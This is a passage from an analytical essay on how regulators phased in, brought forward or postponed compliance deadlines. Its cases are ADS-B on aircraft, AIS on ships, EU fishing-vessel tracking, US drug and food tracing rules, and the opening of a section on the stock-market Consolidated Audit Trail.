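The cost of equipping a small aircraft roughly halved. In 2014, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *Watchdog report highlights problems with NextGen mandate* put it at $5,000 to $6,000 or more. By the time the FAA designed its rebate, announced in 2016, a minimal system cost about $2,000 plus installation. The FAA later estimated the cost at $2,532 in 2019 dollars, including installation, certification and maintenance.

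These figures are not strictly comparable. The owners' association was pressing for cheaper options and had no reason to quote the lowest price. The FAA's estimate excludes any GPS upgrade, which some older aircraft also needed. In readers' comments under General Aviation News' *Almost 80,000 GA aircraft ADS-B equipped* (2019), one owner reported paying about $1,800 for a wingtip unit and $300 to have a mechanic fit it, while another put the cost at $7,000 to $11,000.

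Adoption was slow even after the equipment became cheaper. The FAA had expected 10% of general aviation aircraft to have ADS-B by September 2014, but an inspector general's report two years later still put the share at about 10%, according to Aviation Today's *New Report Outlines Avionics Equipage Issues for NextGen* (2016). Nearly 5,000 of the equipped aircraft could not broadcast properly.

The number of aircraft equipped with ADS-B had reached 10,000 in March 2015 (Trautvetter, *FAA*, 2015) and 61,101 in August 2018 (General Aviation News, *Is your plane ADS-B equipped*, 2018). It was 111,400 on 1 December 2019. Owners therefore equipped about 1,250 aircraft a month in the first interval and more than 3,100 a month in the second.

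DOT Office of Inspector General (2019) counted only aircraft that the FAA expected to need ADS-B. The table combines its data with the FAA's November 2019 briefing. The May 2018 shares use the 2019 fleet sizes.

| Fleet | May 2018 | June 2019 | November 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large airlines | 33% | 81% | 95% |
| Regional airlines | 31% | 73% | 92% |
| General aviation | 28% | 44% | 73% of jets and turboprops, 48% of piston aircraft |

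In May 2018, eight years after the rule, the large airlines had done only a third of the installation work. They equipped about 86 aircraft a month that summer and about 230 a month from October. The FAA had argued in 2010 that a distant deadline would let most airlines install the equipment during scheduled maintenance. The deadline did allow that, but most airlines left the work until the last two years. Smaller airlines, most of which had a dozen aircraft or fewer, were further behind, with 8% of their aircraft ready in May 2018 and 44% in June 2019.

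Industry officials had warned since 2014 that repair shops might not cope with a late rush. In 2015 the head of the manufacturers' association urged owners to buy before the queues grew. The airlines finished on time, so installers had enough capacity for them. The official counts cover aircraft, not workshop prices, so it is less clear whether small owners faced higher labour charges or longer waits because of the rush.

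The rush to install ADS-B continued after the deadline. Owners equipped another 21,175 aircraft in just over five months of 2020, according to NBAA (2020), the business aviation association, and most of these were probably small or experimental aircraft and helicopters. Using May 2020 data, the FAA estimated that 57,000 general aviation aircraft still had no ADS-B. By April 2025 about 137,800 had it, and the agency thought up to 20,000 more might follow. Some owners who equipped late had presumably decided they could stay out of the busiest airspace for a while. Because the deadline applied only in certain airspace, it worked for them more like a gradual phase-in.

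### How the FAA pulled adoption forward

After the 2014 audit, the owners' association asked for more flexibility and complained that its members did not know when or how to equip their aircraft. The FAA kept the deadline. On 28 October 2014 it held a "Call to Action" meeting with pilots, operators and manufacturers to identify what was stopping people from complying, as an FAA paper describes. A joint working group then took up the obstacles, including privacy, official guidance and the price of equipment for small aircraft, and Aviation Today's *Equip 2020* (2015) reported on its progress. In 2018 Congress ordered the FAA to list the remaining barriers and plan how to remove them, but did not change the deadline.

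The $500 rebate was for owners of single-engine piston aeroplanes registered in the US before 2016. The FAA thought these owners were the most likely to delay because of cost. A survey had found that a price below $2,000 would persuade many of them to install the equipment, and the rebate brought a basic system below that price. To collect it, an owner had to make a test flight in the airspace the rule covers, a sensible condition given the number of faulty installations.

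The FAA had about $10 million for 20,000 rebates of $500 each. It gave out roughly half in the year from September 2016. When it reopened the programme in October 2018, owners reserved the rest by 13 May 2019. Applications ran at 30 to 40 a day in 2018 and about 60 a day in 2019. The rebate was the same in both rounds and equipment prices had changed little, so the approaching deadline probably did more than the $500 to prompt owners to apply. Many owners who took the rebate would have bought the equipment anyway, but the FAA's figures cannot show how many.

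Some airlines had GPS receivers that could not always meet the rule's accuracy standard. In August 2015 the FAA granted them Exemption 12555, which let them keep those receivers until 31 December 2024. They had to apply by August 2018 and still install the transmitter by 2020. This was narrower than an extension, because controllers would receive a signal from these aircraft on time, even if it did not always meet the accuracy standard.

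Operators of aircraft without ADS-B can still ask to enter the covered airspace through an FAA website at least an hour ahead, but the agency grants these requests only as exceptions. The FAA had not finished the website in November 2019, when it expected 2,400 to 6,600 of the 44,000 daily flights in that airspace to lack ADS-B just after the deadline. It could accept that number because controllers still had radar. Radar made the deadline much easier to keep, since owners who missed it would cause inconvenience rather than danger.

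The armed forces were a large exception. According to Defense Daily's *Military to Have 2,936 Aircraft with ADS-B Out by Jan. 1*, they had fitted ADS-B to 2,936 aircraft, 21% of their inventory, by the deadline. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, had found that the Defense Department had no cohesive plans for meeting the requirement (GAO, 2018).

### Europe's moving dates

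The EU rule covers only aircraft that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms or can cruise faster than 250 knots, so it applies to airliners and larger business aircraft. In 2014 the EU moved the deadline for existing aircraft from December 2017 to June 2020.

By late 2019 operators were hearing rumours of a further delay to 2025. In response, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, confirmed in *ADS-B out* (2019) that the June 2020 deadline still applied, but said that problems carrying out the regulation had led it to propose a possible transition until 2025. An airline that had not yet booked its retrofits could reasonably take that as a reason to wait.

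In April 2020 the European Commission postponed the deadline by six months, to 7 December 2020, and its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/587* (2020) gives the pandemic as the reason. The regulation also gave existing aircraft until 7 June 2023 if their operators had a retrofit programme in place by December 2020. The safety agency had proposed a transition months before Covid-19 was known, so the pandemic does not explain this longer delay. SESAR Deployment Manager, which coordinates Europe's air traffic upgrades, also called the amendment "long-anticipated" in its press release *Transitional regime for ADS-B airborne stakeholders approved and implementation deadline postponed* (2020).

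The conditions made the extension less unfair than extensions usually are. According to EASA's *Does the SPI IR allow operators to postpone implementation*, operators could not use the later date for an aircraft they had taken EU money to equip. Operators that had paid for their own retrofits on time still got nothing. Aircraft that received their first airworthiness certificate before June 1995 are exempt altogether.

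The FAA was also lucky that its deadline passed about two months before the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Nobody knows whether the agency would have kept a June 2020 deadline.

### Why the price fell

Most of the fall in price came before most of the sales. By 2016 a basic ADS-B system cost about $2,000 plus installation, but only about a tenth of general aviation aircraft had one. Over the next three years the number of general aviation aircraft with ADS-B rose roughly fivefold, which is more than two doublings. The price barely changed in that time, though under Wright's law, with a 20% drop per doubling, it would have fallen by about another 40%.

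The passage of time does not explain the prices much better. Radio and GPS chips kept getting cheaper after 2016, so a price that tracked the cost of parts should have kept falling too. Either effect could still have affected prices without being visible, because installation labour and certification do not get cheaper with chips, and both the rebate and the late rush gave makers less reason to cut prices.

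Competition among manufacturers best fits the timing of the price drop. By March 2015 more than a dozen products were on the market and prices had already fallen, though only 10,000 aircraft had ADS-B. Manufacturers could invest ahead of sales because the rule required 100,000 or more small aircraft to have the equipment by a known date. The inspector general's final audit, in December 2019, found that operators were installing ADS-B mainly because of the mandate, so without it the market would have been much smaller.

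It is hard to separate how much the certain deadline and competition among manufacturers each lowered prices, because the certain deadline probably caused the competition. Separating them would require evidence from a similar market where the deadline was in doubt, and that evidence is missing. Europe is a poor comparison because its rule excludes the small aircraft for which US prices fell most clearly, and the same manufacturers sell in both places. Most likely, the mandate created the competition and the competition lowered prices, with cheaper parts helping to an unknown extent.

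An owner who bought the equipment in 2014 paid perhaps $3,000 more than one who waited two years, and got little extra benefit because the controllers' systems were not ready. Waiting was the sensible choice for most small owners. Falling prices made the rule affordable but also encouraged them to put off buying.

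## Identification transmitters on ships

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is the nearest equivalent on ships to position broadcasting on aircraft. Governments brought its last deadlines forward by as much as three years, although when they change a phased deadline they usually postpone it, as the EU did for aircraft.

An AIS unit broadcasts over VHF, the short-range radio band ships use to talk to each other. Every two to ten seconds it sends the ship's identity number, which radar does not provide, along with its position, course and speed. Every six minutes it adds the name, type, dimensions, destination and draught (how deep the ship sits in the water). Professional Mariner's *AIS makes its presence felt* reports that other ships and shore stations can receive this from 20 nautical miles away or more. The signal also carries around river bends that block radar.

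The ship's instruments supply position and speed, but people type in much of the rest. A technician enters the identity number and dimensions at installation. The crew enters the draught and destination for each voyage, and has to update the ship's status, such as "at anchor" or "under way".

### The original schedule and the faster one

The requirement is part of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted it in 2000. A record kept by the Nippon Foundation shows that an IMO sub-committee had agreed to include AIS only after "a lengthy discussion" and had settled on dates that varied by type and size of ship. Ships built on or after 1 July 2002 had to carry AIS from the start. The table shows the dates for existing ships in the IMO text of 2000 and after the change in December 2002.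 Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume.

| Existing ships | Date set in 2000 | Date set in December 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger ships | 1 July 2003 | Unchanged |
| Tankers | First safety equipment survey from 1 July 2003 | Unchanged |
| Others of 50,000 gross tonnage or more | 1 July 2004 | Unchanged |
| Others of 10,000 to 50,000 | 1 July 2005 | First survey after 1 July 2004, or 31 December 2004 if earlier |
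| Others of 3,000 to 10,000 | 1 July 2006 | Same |
| Others of 300 to 3,000 | 1 July 2007 | Same |
| Ships on domestic voyages only | 1 July 2008 | Unchanged |

A transmitter costs about the same on any ship, so the original schedule started with the owners who could most easily afford one. Governments could also exempt a ship due to leave service within two years of its deadline.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments began to see AIS as a way to identify ships before they reached port. In February 2002 an IMO working group recommended a faster schedule for ships of 500 gross tonnage and above on international voyages, according to a briefing reproduced in Steamship Mutual's *IMO agrees raft of measures to bolster ship security* (2010). The 2000 rule had no clause for speeding up the dates after an incident, so governments had to amend the treaty. They did so that December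 at a London conference attended by 109 governments, according to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

The conference went further than the working group and included ships down to 300 gross tonnage. Its resolution, in IMO's *Consideration and Adoption of Amendments to the International Convention* (2002), replaced the last three dates with one and required ships to keep AIS switched on at all times, with some exceptions to protect navigational information. The smallest ships lost the most time, 30 to 36 months depending on when their survey was due, but still had about two years' notice. IMO's web page *AIS transponders* wrongly describes ships under 50,000 gross tonnage as exempt under the original rule.

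The US set even earlier deadlines for its own vessels. In July 2003 the Coast Guard extended AIS to about 4,100 domestic vessels outside SOLAS, including tugs, ferries and fishing boats, with deadlines that varied by location. Vessels on the St. Mary's River had until the end of 2003, while those around New York, Houston, San Francisco and Puget Sound had another year. At a hearing that month, owners of ferries and fishing boats warned that the cost could bankrupt many small businesses.

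### Supply and installation

By August 2003 ten manufacturers had Coast Guard approval for an AIS model, but only five units also had the required approval from the US radio regulator. Furuno had sold more than 4,000 units worldwide and Japan Radio 3,500. An official at Japan Radio's US division thought that 80,000 vessels would need a unit. By that estimate, the two makers had supplied less than a tenth of the market 17 months before the deadline. More products followed, and Maritime Reporter's *AIS Buyer's Guide* (2004) described how the faster mandate had stirred up the industry.

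Furuno charged $6,995 for a transmitter and Japan Radio $7,995, close to the $7,000 the Coast Guard had estimated. The Coast Guard estimated another $2,000 for installation and $330 for training. The manufacturers' prices date from the middle of the rush, and there is little evidence of what owners paid at the end of 2004, when a shortage would have raised prices the most.

The quality of installation suffered more clearly. The Panama Canal required AIS from 1 July 2003 and soon found units that broadcast the wrong dimensions, ran outdated software or sent no heading because nobody had connected them to the ship's compass. The rule also allowed displays as small as three lines of 16 characters. The operations director of a Canadian shipping company called such a display useless for navigation, and a Mississippi pilot found one captain's unit at the back of the bridge by the chart table. Many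 older radars could not show AIS data, and IMO did not require new radars to do so until July 2008.

Training lagged too. *AIS Update*, in the British ships' pilots' magazine The Pilot, called the introduction of AIS the fastest of any compulsory system in IMO's history. It reported a July 2003 survey by pilots at two British ports, in which no ship's officer had received formal training in AIS, though 42% of respondents thought the manual and the technician's advice were enough.

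The US government was also late with its part of the system. The Coast Guard could quickly start receiving AIS signals in ten areas where it already monitored traffic, but in July 2004 the cost and completion date of a nationwide network were still uncertain, according to GAO. The US had also sold one of the two AIS radio channels to a private company, MariTEL, which by early 2004 wanted $270 million in compensation. In the US, ships got transmitters before the shore network was finished, whereas the FAA had built its ground stations for aircraft years before most owners bought transmitters. Ships could still use each other's signals from the first day.

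### How accurate the data were

In *Training and Technology Onboard Ship*, Bailey, Ellis and Sampson (2008) of Cardiff University measured errors in ships' identification transmissions in the Dover Strait, where ships heading south-west also report their details to the coastguard by radio. They had coastguard operators compare the transmissions with the radio reports for a week each October.

| Year | Ships | Ships with wrong AIS data |
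|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 806 | 10.4% |
| 2005 | 901 | 7.9% |
| 2007 | 940 | 3.5% |

Most errors were in the destination and draught. The fall in errors is probably real, but the figures may exaggerate it because by 2007 operators had lost some interest in small mistakes. They had also begun to read the draught from the AIS screen and ask the officer to confirm it, so an error would go undetected if the officer simply agreed. Errors in ships' identification data rose between 2004 and 2005 before falling. A rush of installations just before the last deadline could explain the rise, although the numbers are small.

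Other measurements gave much higher rates. Harati Mokhtari (2007), in *Impact of Automatic Identification System (AIS) on Safety of Marine Navigation*, checked 94 ships at Liverpool in 2005 against the port's database and their radar tracks. The ship type was wrong or vague for 74%, the length for 47% and the status for 30%. One ship doing 10 knots was shown as moored. But many of these errors were small. Most of the wrong lengths were out by five metres or less, and many of the wrong types were labels such as "cargo" on a tanker. About 11% of the ships either gave their length as zero or were more than five metres out. None had a wrong name, call sign or identity number.

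His second study used 400,059 reports from around the world in March 2005. About 8% had at least one obvious error in identity, position, course or speed, such as a latitude above 90 degrees. This is a minimum, because a false but plausible position would have passed the check. He also cites an estimate that 80% of messages contained some error. The figures range from 8% to 80% mostly because researchers counted different things as errors, so none of them is a definitive error rate for AIS.

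Identity errors were rarer but more serious, because only the identity number separates one ship's signal from another's. Harati Mokhtari found up to 25 ships using the number 1193046, apparently a factory default that installers had never changed. When two ships share a number, a receiver can swap their details. One harbour vessel in a British port appeared for four days as a 220-metre ship bound for Casablanca.

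Harati Mokhtari argues that making AIS mandatory quickly, without enough earlier research, weakened the system. The evidence supports this only in part. Neither he nor the Cardiff team had a comparison group of ships that fitted AIS more slowly. Wrong dimensions and default numbers are installers' mistakes, which a rush makes more likely, but a crew that forgets to change "moored" to "under way" would probably forget under any schedule.

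The faster timetable removed most of the chance to learn from the early ships. The Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, was collecting users' reports so that makers could improve later units. It identified the main causes of trouble, including wrong headings, in October 2004 (MarineLink's *AIS*, 2004), less than three months before the final deadline. Under the original dates, ships below 3,000 gross tonnage would have had until mid-2007 to benefit from these findings. Annual tests of the equipment became compulsory only in July 2012, according to *SOLAS* (2012), a notice from the ship insurer West P&I.

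AIS also changed how officers behaved, because seeing the other ship's name made it easy to call by radio. In the Dover study, the share of ships that radioed another ship rose from 11.5% in 2004 to 20.8% in 2007, and nearly all the calls in 2007 were about avoiding a collision. Britain's coastguard agency advises against such calls because two officers can misunderstand each other or agree to break the rules on who gives way.

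The deadlines were accelerated to improve security, but the security results were mixed. Names and identity numbers were among the more reliable fields, but a crew with something to hide can enter false details or switch the unit off. Shephard Media's *Windward highlights AIS manipulation* describes a report in which the data company Windward put the share of ships that were silent for a tenth of the time at 27%. Windward sells analysis of such gaps, and a gap can also occur because no receiver is near. Anyone can receive the signal, and in December 2004, the month of the final deadline, IMO's safety committee condemned websites that published ships' positions as a danger to the ships.

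### Satellite tracking of fishing boats

The EU has taken much longer to extend a similar duty to fishing boats. Its vessel monitoring system uses a satellite device that sends a boat's position to the national fisheries authority instead of broadcasting it. The EU required the device on boats over 24 metres long from 2000, over 18 metres from 2004, over 15 metres from 2005, and 12 metres or longer from 2012.

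Boats shorter than 12 metres, which make up most of the fleet, come last. ICSF, a group that supports small-scale fishers, reports that electronic tracking of the small-scale fleet starts on 10 January 2028 under a regulation adopted in 2023. Countries may exempt some coastal boats under 9 metres until 31 December 2029, according to the European Parliament's *Fisheries control*. Boats under 12 metres can use a portable device that sends its data over any network, so owners need not install a satellite unit. Waiting brought a cheaper option, but it left most boats untracked for decades.

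Cameras are also due on 10 January 2028 on boats of 18 metres or more that FiskerForum describes as having a high risk of breaking the ban on throwing unwanted fish back into the sea. The camera requirement was the most disputed part of the law. In 2021 the European Parliament's fisheries committee wanted cameras to be voluntary, but the full Parliament voted to make them compulsory for a minimum share of boats (European Parliament's *Revision of the fisheries control system*). England plans to require cameras on large pelagic trawlers, which catch shoaling fish such as mackerel, from November 2028. Most of that fleet already has them, according to Defra's *New cameras and sensors to help protect fish stocks & marine life*.

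The 2028 dates stand, but the rest of the regulation, most of which took effect on 10 January 2026, has had a difficult start. Nine days later, Spain agreed with its fishing industry that errors in logbook estimates for catches under 50 kilograms would not count as breaches if the landing declaration was correct (Baird Maritime, *Spanish fisheries ministry and fishing sector agree on regulatory flexibilities*, 2026). On 3 December 2026, the EU's fisheries commissioner promised targeted changes to the fisheries rules by the end of 2027 or early 2028 (Cyprus Mail, *Kadis outlines EU fisheries reforms, pledges tangible results by 2028*, 2026). He did not list later dates for tracking or cameras, but the changes could arrive at the same time as the 2028 deadlines, which gives boat owners a reason to wait before buying the equipment.

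### Why governments could bring the ship dates forward

The technology was ready when the conference met. Pilots in Tampa, Florida, had tested AIS prototypes as early as 1996, IMO had adopted a performance standard in 1998, and new ships had been required to carry the equipment for five months. A similar decision about aircraft in 2010 would have failed because the FAA had not yet approved any manufacturer's design.

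Ten makers sold much the same product worldwide, so regulators had few designs to approve. The new date also carried little commercial risk for these makers, since shipowners who would have bought a unit by 2007 now had to buy it by 2004. Relying on so few makers was still somewhat risky, because a serious fault in one popular model could have left thousands of ships without a working unit.

The treaty's amendment procedure also helped. An amendment to this part of SOLAS takes effect unless more than a third of member governments, or those with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object by a set date. The conference could therefore make 1 July 2004 the legal start date without waiting for each parliament to ratify the change.

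Ships also had few ways to avoid the rule. Surveyors already checked their safety equipment every year, and a country can inspect any foreign ship that enters its ports. A missing signal is easy to notice because the ship still appears on radar, but without a name. The St. Lawrence Seaway asked ships before they arrived whether they had AIS, and sent those without it a list of suppliers in Montreal. The Panama Canal rented out portable units for $150 a transit until 31 December 2004, so ships whose owners were late could still get through.

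## Electronic tracing of prescription medicines

A tracing record for a box of medicine is useful only if the next firm to own the box can read the record and match it to what arrived, whereas an AIS transmitter helps every ship within radio range as soon as its owner switches it on. The United States has been building a tracing system since November 2013, when Congress passed the Drug Supply Chain Security Act (DSCSA) to protect patients from counterfeit, stolen and contaminated drugs. Congress allowed ten years, but thirteen years after the law passed, small pharmacies are still exempt from the last stage.

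### What the law requires

Congress phased in the tracing duty by level of detail and by each company's place in the supply chain. The table lists the main dates in the *Drug Quality and Security Act*, which contains the tracing law.

| Date in the law | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Makers and wholesalers | Pass on a record of each sale, on paper or electronically |
| July 2015 | Pharmacies | Refuse medicines that come without a record |
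| November 2017 | Makers | Put a unique code on each package |
| November 2019 | Wholesalers | Trade only in coded packages |
| November 2020 | Pharmacies | Trade only in coded packages |
| 27 November 2023 | Everyone | Exchange electronic records that include each package's code |

The early records generally identified medicines by lot, a production batch that can contain thousands of packages. A counterfeit labeled with a genuine lot number would match such a record. The package code is a square barcode that adds a serial number, so a fake can be detected if its number is unknown or belongs to a package somewhere else.

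The three-year gap between the makers' and pharmacies' deadlines left time to sell older, uncoded packages. Congress also told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, to decide which existing uncoded stock to exempt.

Until 2023 a seller had to hand over the product's ownership history along with the details of its own sale. Now it passes on only the sale details, and every firm keeps its own records. To trace a suspect package, investigators ask each owner in turn, back to the maker, so one firm without usable records interrupts the trace.

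### Why one late group holds up the others

Most of the industry exchanges records in the EPCIS format, which the standards body GS1 maintains. A maker that ships a pallet also sends a file listing every package's serial number and the case it is in. The wholesaler can then scan a sealed case and infer what is inside. If a packing line put one bottle in the wrong case, or the file never arrives, the goods have no matching record. The law forbids the wholesaler to accept a medicine without its record, so it has to hold the goods until the maker corrects the file, or send them back. In September 2024 these corrections typically took several days, according to *PDG-FDA Stakeholder Listening Sessions* (2024), a report by the nonprofit industry body Partnership for DSCSA Governance.

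If 90% of makers, 90% of wholesalers and 90% of pharmacies are ready, and each firm's readiness is independent of the others', about 73% of packages (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) will have a good record at every step. Truck recorders work independently of each other, so 90% compliance gives roughly 90% of the benefit. Kaplow's argument that the last tenth of a reform adds little is therefore much weaker for a supply chain.

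The effect of a delay depends on which group is late. If manufacturers are late, no one further down the supply chain has data to read. The National Community Pharmacists Association, which represents independent pharmacies, told FDA that many of its members would not assess whether they needed a software product until complete data began to arrive (NCPA 2024). If pharmacies are late, the records are still good up to the wholesaler, but the wholesaler must keep supplying those pharmacies in the old way. The Healthcare Distribution Alliance, the wholesalers' trade body, said that running lot-level and package-level systems side by side would mean rebuilding its members' information systems (HDA 2024).

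This suggests starting with manufacturers and working down the supply chain. Congress did that for the package codes, but it set one deadline for everyone for the electronic records, which depend on the chain much more than the codes do.

An earlier deadline for one group can also affect a group with a later deadline. From August 2025 wholesalers could take back unsold medicine only if they could match it to their own sale. Pharmacies had more time to meet the same requirement, but in practice they had to return medicine to the wholesaler that sold it to them. National Law Review's *Exemptions from the Drug Supply Chain Security Act Enhanced Drug Distribution Security* treats the wholesalers' date as the effective deadline for pharmacies too.

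### A year without enforcement

FDA had already delayed parts of the law. In December 2014 it put off enforcing a requirement due to take effect in 2015, and in June 2017 it gave manufacturers another year to add the package codes. Pink Sheet's *As Supply Chain Partners Ramp Up For November DSCSA Deadline* (2023) lists both delays. In 2020 FDA postponed some checks by wholesalers and pharmacies until 2023.

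Preparation for the final stage was slow. Two years before the deadline, 57% of manufacturers in a wholesalers' survey had no working data connections, according to Packaging World's *HDA Survey Offers Some Troubling DSCSA Prep Results*. By mid-2022, 75% of manufacturers planned to send complete data on time (RAPS 2022). At a webinar in August 2023, 28% of participants said their organisations were fully ready and 55% said they were partly ready. The software supplier LSPedia reported an error rate of almost 10% at the webinar, but said the average time to resolve a discrepancy had fallen from about 20 days in February to 76 hours in July.

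On 25 August 2023, three months before the deadline, FDA announced that it would not enforce most of the new requirements until 27 November 2024. This was soft enforcement, because the requirements still took legal effect. NABP's *What Trading Partners Need to Know Before the DSCSA Deadline* noted that FDA had warned firms not to treat the extra year as a reason to delay.

In June 2023 the wholesalers had instead proposed a two-year sequence. For the first year makers would keep sending lot-level data while building up package-level data. For the next six months they would send both, so that wholesalers could fix their own systems. In the last six months wholesalers would pass package-level data to pharmacies, which would then make their own adjustments. Without such steps, the wholesalers said, a later deadline "just moves the date" on which the problems appear. They also feared a year in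 which some makers sent the new files and others the old ones. Pharmacy groups wanted their own date to be no earlier than February 2026 (NCPA 2023).

FDA did not set separate dates for each group within the extra year, although the wholesalers asked again in February 2024 (HDA 2024). The data were still poor that summer. Partnership for DSCSA Governance's *DSCSA Implementation Survey Results* (2025) reports that in June 2024 only one of 26 wholesalers routinely received complete data for at least 80% of the product it bought. The chain pharmacies' association heard from members that about 25% to 50% of their products came with accurate, complete data (NACDS 2024), and independent pharmacies often put the figure at 20% to 40% (NCPA 2024). Both of these estimates are anecdotal and come from trade associations' letters asking for relief.

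On 27 August 2024, FDA officials told a wholesalers' meeting that they would keep the November deadline. A manager at the drug maker Novartis replied that 25% to 30% of the industry was not sending the data and that progress had been "very slight" (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA officials resist calls to further delay DSCSA enforcement*). In September, wholesalers told FDA that a quarter of the packages reaching their distribution centres might lack accurate records. Members of Congress asked for broad exemptions on 7 October, and FDA granted them two days later.

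### Exemptions that ended one group at a time

This time FDA staggered the dates by each company's place in the supply chain, in the letter *DSCSA Exemptions from Section 582(g)(1) and Other Requirements of the FD&C Act* (2024). It had already exempted small pharmacies in June 2024.

| Group | Exempt until | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Makers and repackagers | 27 May 2025 | Most complied |
| Wholesalers | 27 August 2025 | Most complied |
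| Pharmacies with 26 or more pharmacists and technicians | 27 November 2025 | No further general exemption |
| Smaller pharmacies | 27 November 2026 | Extended to 27 November 2027 |

The exemptions for the first three groups covered only firms that had set up data connections with their trading partners or could document that they had tried. Firms that had done nothing since 2023 did not qualify. However, firms did not have to tell FDA that they were using an exemption, so the agency had no list of exempt firms to check.

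A package that a maker sold before its compliance date also stayed exempt as it moved down the supply chain, so no wholesaler had to pull old stock. The sector-wide dates avoided much of the confusion the industry had feared from hundreds of separate waiver requests. A pharmacy with three suppliers could have faced three or more overlapping waivers, each of which might or might not cover a given delivery.

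Data quality improved quickly. By March 2025, three in four wholesalers in the industry survey received complete data for at least 80% of what they bought, up from one in 26 the previous June. Six in ten pharmacies received it for more than 60% of their purchases, up from a third. Wholesalers were slower to send data on than to receive it, which is expected given the order of the supply chain. Among those that answered both surveys, 43% sent complete data for at least 80% of what they sold.

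The samples are small and shrank from 138 respondents to 79, and firms that answer such surveys are probably better prepared than average. Some answers also conflict, since makers reported sending data to a smaller share of their customers in 2025 than in 2024, while wholesalers reported receiving much more.

*Most distributors met DSCSA requirements by August deadline* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the wholesalers' alliance put the median rate of accurate item-level data at 98.5%, and that its president credited FDA's extension. Packaging World's *Improving DSCSA Data Exchange Accuracy* gives another alliance figure of accurate data for over 93% of order lines. A median also doesn't show the worst cases, which are the most likely to leave a pharmacy short of a medicine.

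### What happened on 27 November 2026

Small pharmacies took on no new duty at the last date, in November 2026, because FDA had extended their exemption by a year on 6 August 2026. The November 2026 date now matters mainly for the size threshold, because a pharmacy counts as small if the company that owns it had 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and qualified technicians on that day. The earlier exemption used staff numbers from November 2024, according to Mondaq's *FDA Extends DSCSA Exemption For Small Pharmacies Through November 27, 2027*. A company that had too many staff in 2024 but has shrunk since may now qualify.

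FDA's stated reason is a study that the law required it to commission. An independent consultant has to find out whether small pharmacies can get the software and hardware, whether the cost is prohibitive, and whether the equipment would work with their wholesalers' systems. Congress wanted the study done by May 2022, eight and a half years after the law was enacted. FDA asked for comments on the study's questions in August 2023 and still described the study as proposed in November 2025. The survey of pharmacies opened in August 2026.

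The new date may also be tight. FDA has up to 180 days after receiving the final report to hold a public meeting on it. Unless the report arrives by the end of May 2027, the 180 days will run past the end of the exemption.

In July 2026 InfiniTrak (2026), a tracing software supplier, offered an add-on for $75 a month to independent pharmacies that use one popular management system, and advertised it as a way to comply before November 2026. Fifteen days later, FDA moved the compliance date. At $900 a year the software alone does not look prohibitive, but the price excludes the staff time needed to check deliveries and resolve errors, which may cost a small pharmacy more.

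The exemption covers only the electronic, package-level duties. Small pharmacies must still buy from authorised suppliers and keep tracing records. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to Pure Indulgence Aesthetics, a dispenser under the law, partly because it could not show that its suppliers were authorised (ArentFox Schiff, *A Refill on Relief*, 2026).

### The food traceability rule

FDA has had even more trouble with food. A 2011 law, now in the U.S. Code's *Enhancing Tracking and Tracing of Food and Recordkeeping*, required FDA to propose extra record-keeping for high-risk foods within two years. FDA issued the final rule in 2022, covering foods such as leafy greens and soft cheeses, and gave every firm the same compliance date, January 2026. Before the rule had ever applied, FDA moved the date to July 2028, partly because, as with medicines, firms that were ready still depended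 on data from suppliers that were not. When the last deadline for medicines slipped, investigators could still use the lot-level records and package codes already in place. The food rule had no earlier stage, so its delay left only older and more general record-keeping duties in force.

### Preventing shortages or teaching firms to wait

The argument that the extensions prevented shortages relies mainly on conditions in autumn 2024. If a quarter of packages lacked accurate records, wholesalers obeying the law would have had to hold or return up to a quarter of the supply. Many suppliers destroy returned medicines, so some of that stock would never have reached patients. FDA was also worried about existing shortages at the time.

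Patients would probably have lost less than a quarter, because firms would have corrected many errors within days and FDA could have kept overlooking breaches. Nearly all the figures also came from trade bodies that wanted more time. Even so, a much smaller loss could have been serious for a medicine with one or two makers, and FDA could not easily have tested the claim without risking such a loss.

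There is also evidence that delay encouraged firms to wait. *Pandemic has challenged industry's implementation of DSCSA* (Eglovitch, 2021) reported a survey that year by the wholesalers' alliance, which found that FDA's postponement of some checks had led some firms to think they could "take their foot off the gas" and defer investment. The pandemic was delaying the same firms, so the survey can't show how much of the slowdown was due to FDA. Pink Sheet's *Pharmaceutical Distributors Seek Extra Measures From US FDA* noted that some firms would be happy with a string of last-minute delays. FDA also insisted in 2022 and again in August 2024 that it would not move its deadline, then gave way both times. Makers that relied on those statements paid early for a system that many of their customers could not yet use.

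Independent pharmacies, by contrast, could hardly test software on data they were not receiving, so waiting was sensible for them whatever they expected FDA to do.

Both readings are partly right, but the timing suggests that FDA's main mistake was how it arranged the extra time. The wholesalers' 2023 plan would have had everyone comply by November 2025, the month the large pharmacies' exemption ended. The industry, apart from small pharmacies, therefore took about as long as the wholesalers had predicted. If FDA had adopted a staggered schedule in 2023, firms would have had up to two years' notice of their dates. Instead, they learned them seven weeks before the 2024 deadline.

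Firms might have let a two-year plan slip too. The rapid improvement between June 2024 and March 2025 spans both the last months before a deadline that FDA said was firm and the first months under the staggered dates, and the surveys do not show how much of it came in each period.

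## The audit trail of US stock and options trades

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a database that tracks every order for a US stock or listed option from when a broker receives it until it trades or is cancelled. The SEC ordered the stock exchanges to create it in 2012, and the exchanges reported that it was complete in July 2024. Brokers had to start reporting in stages, based on their size and the type of record. They could not report until the exchanges had built the database, so the exchanges' delays held up the brokers, much as late drug makers held up wholesalers and pharmacies.

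### What the database records

On 6 May 2010 US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in a "flash crash" that temporarily erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. The SEC found that it could not accurately reconstruct that day's order books (the lists of unfilled offers to buy and sell) from the records it had, according to a letter to the SEC from FINRA (2026), the industry-funded body that supervises brokers.

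FINRA already ran OATS, a reporting system, but it took reports only from FINRA members and left out options and activity on the exchanges. The SEC could also ask brokers for trading records known as "blue sheets", but these covered only completed trades. That was a serious gap, because some manipulators place orders they never intend to fill and cancel them once the price moves.

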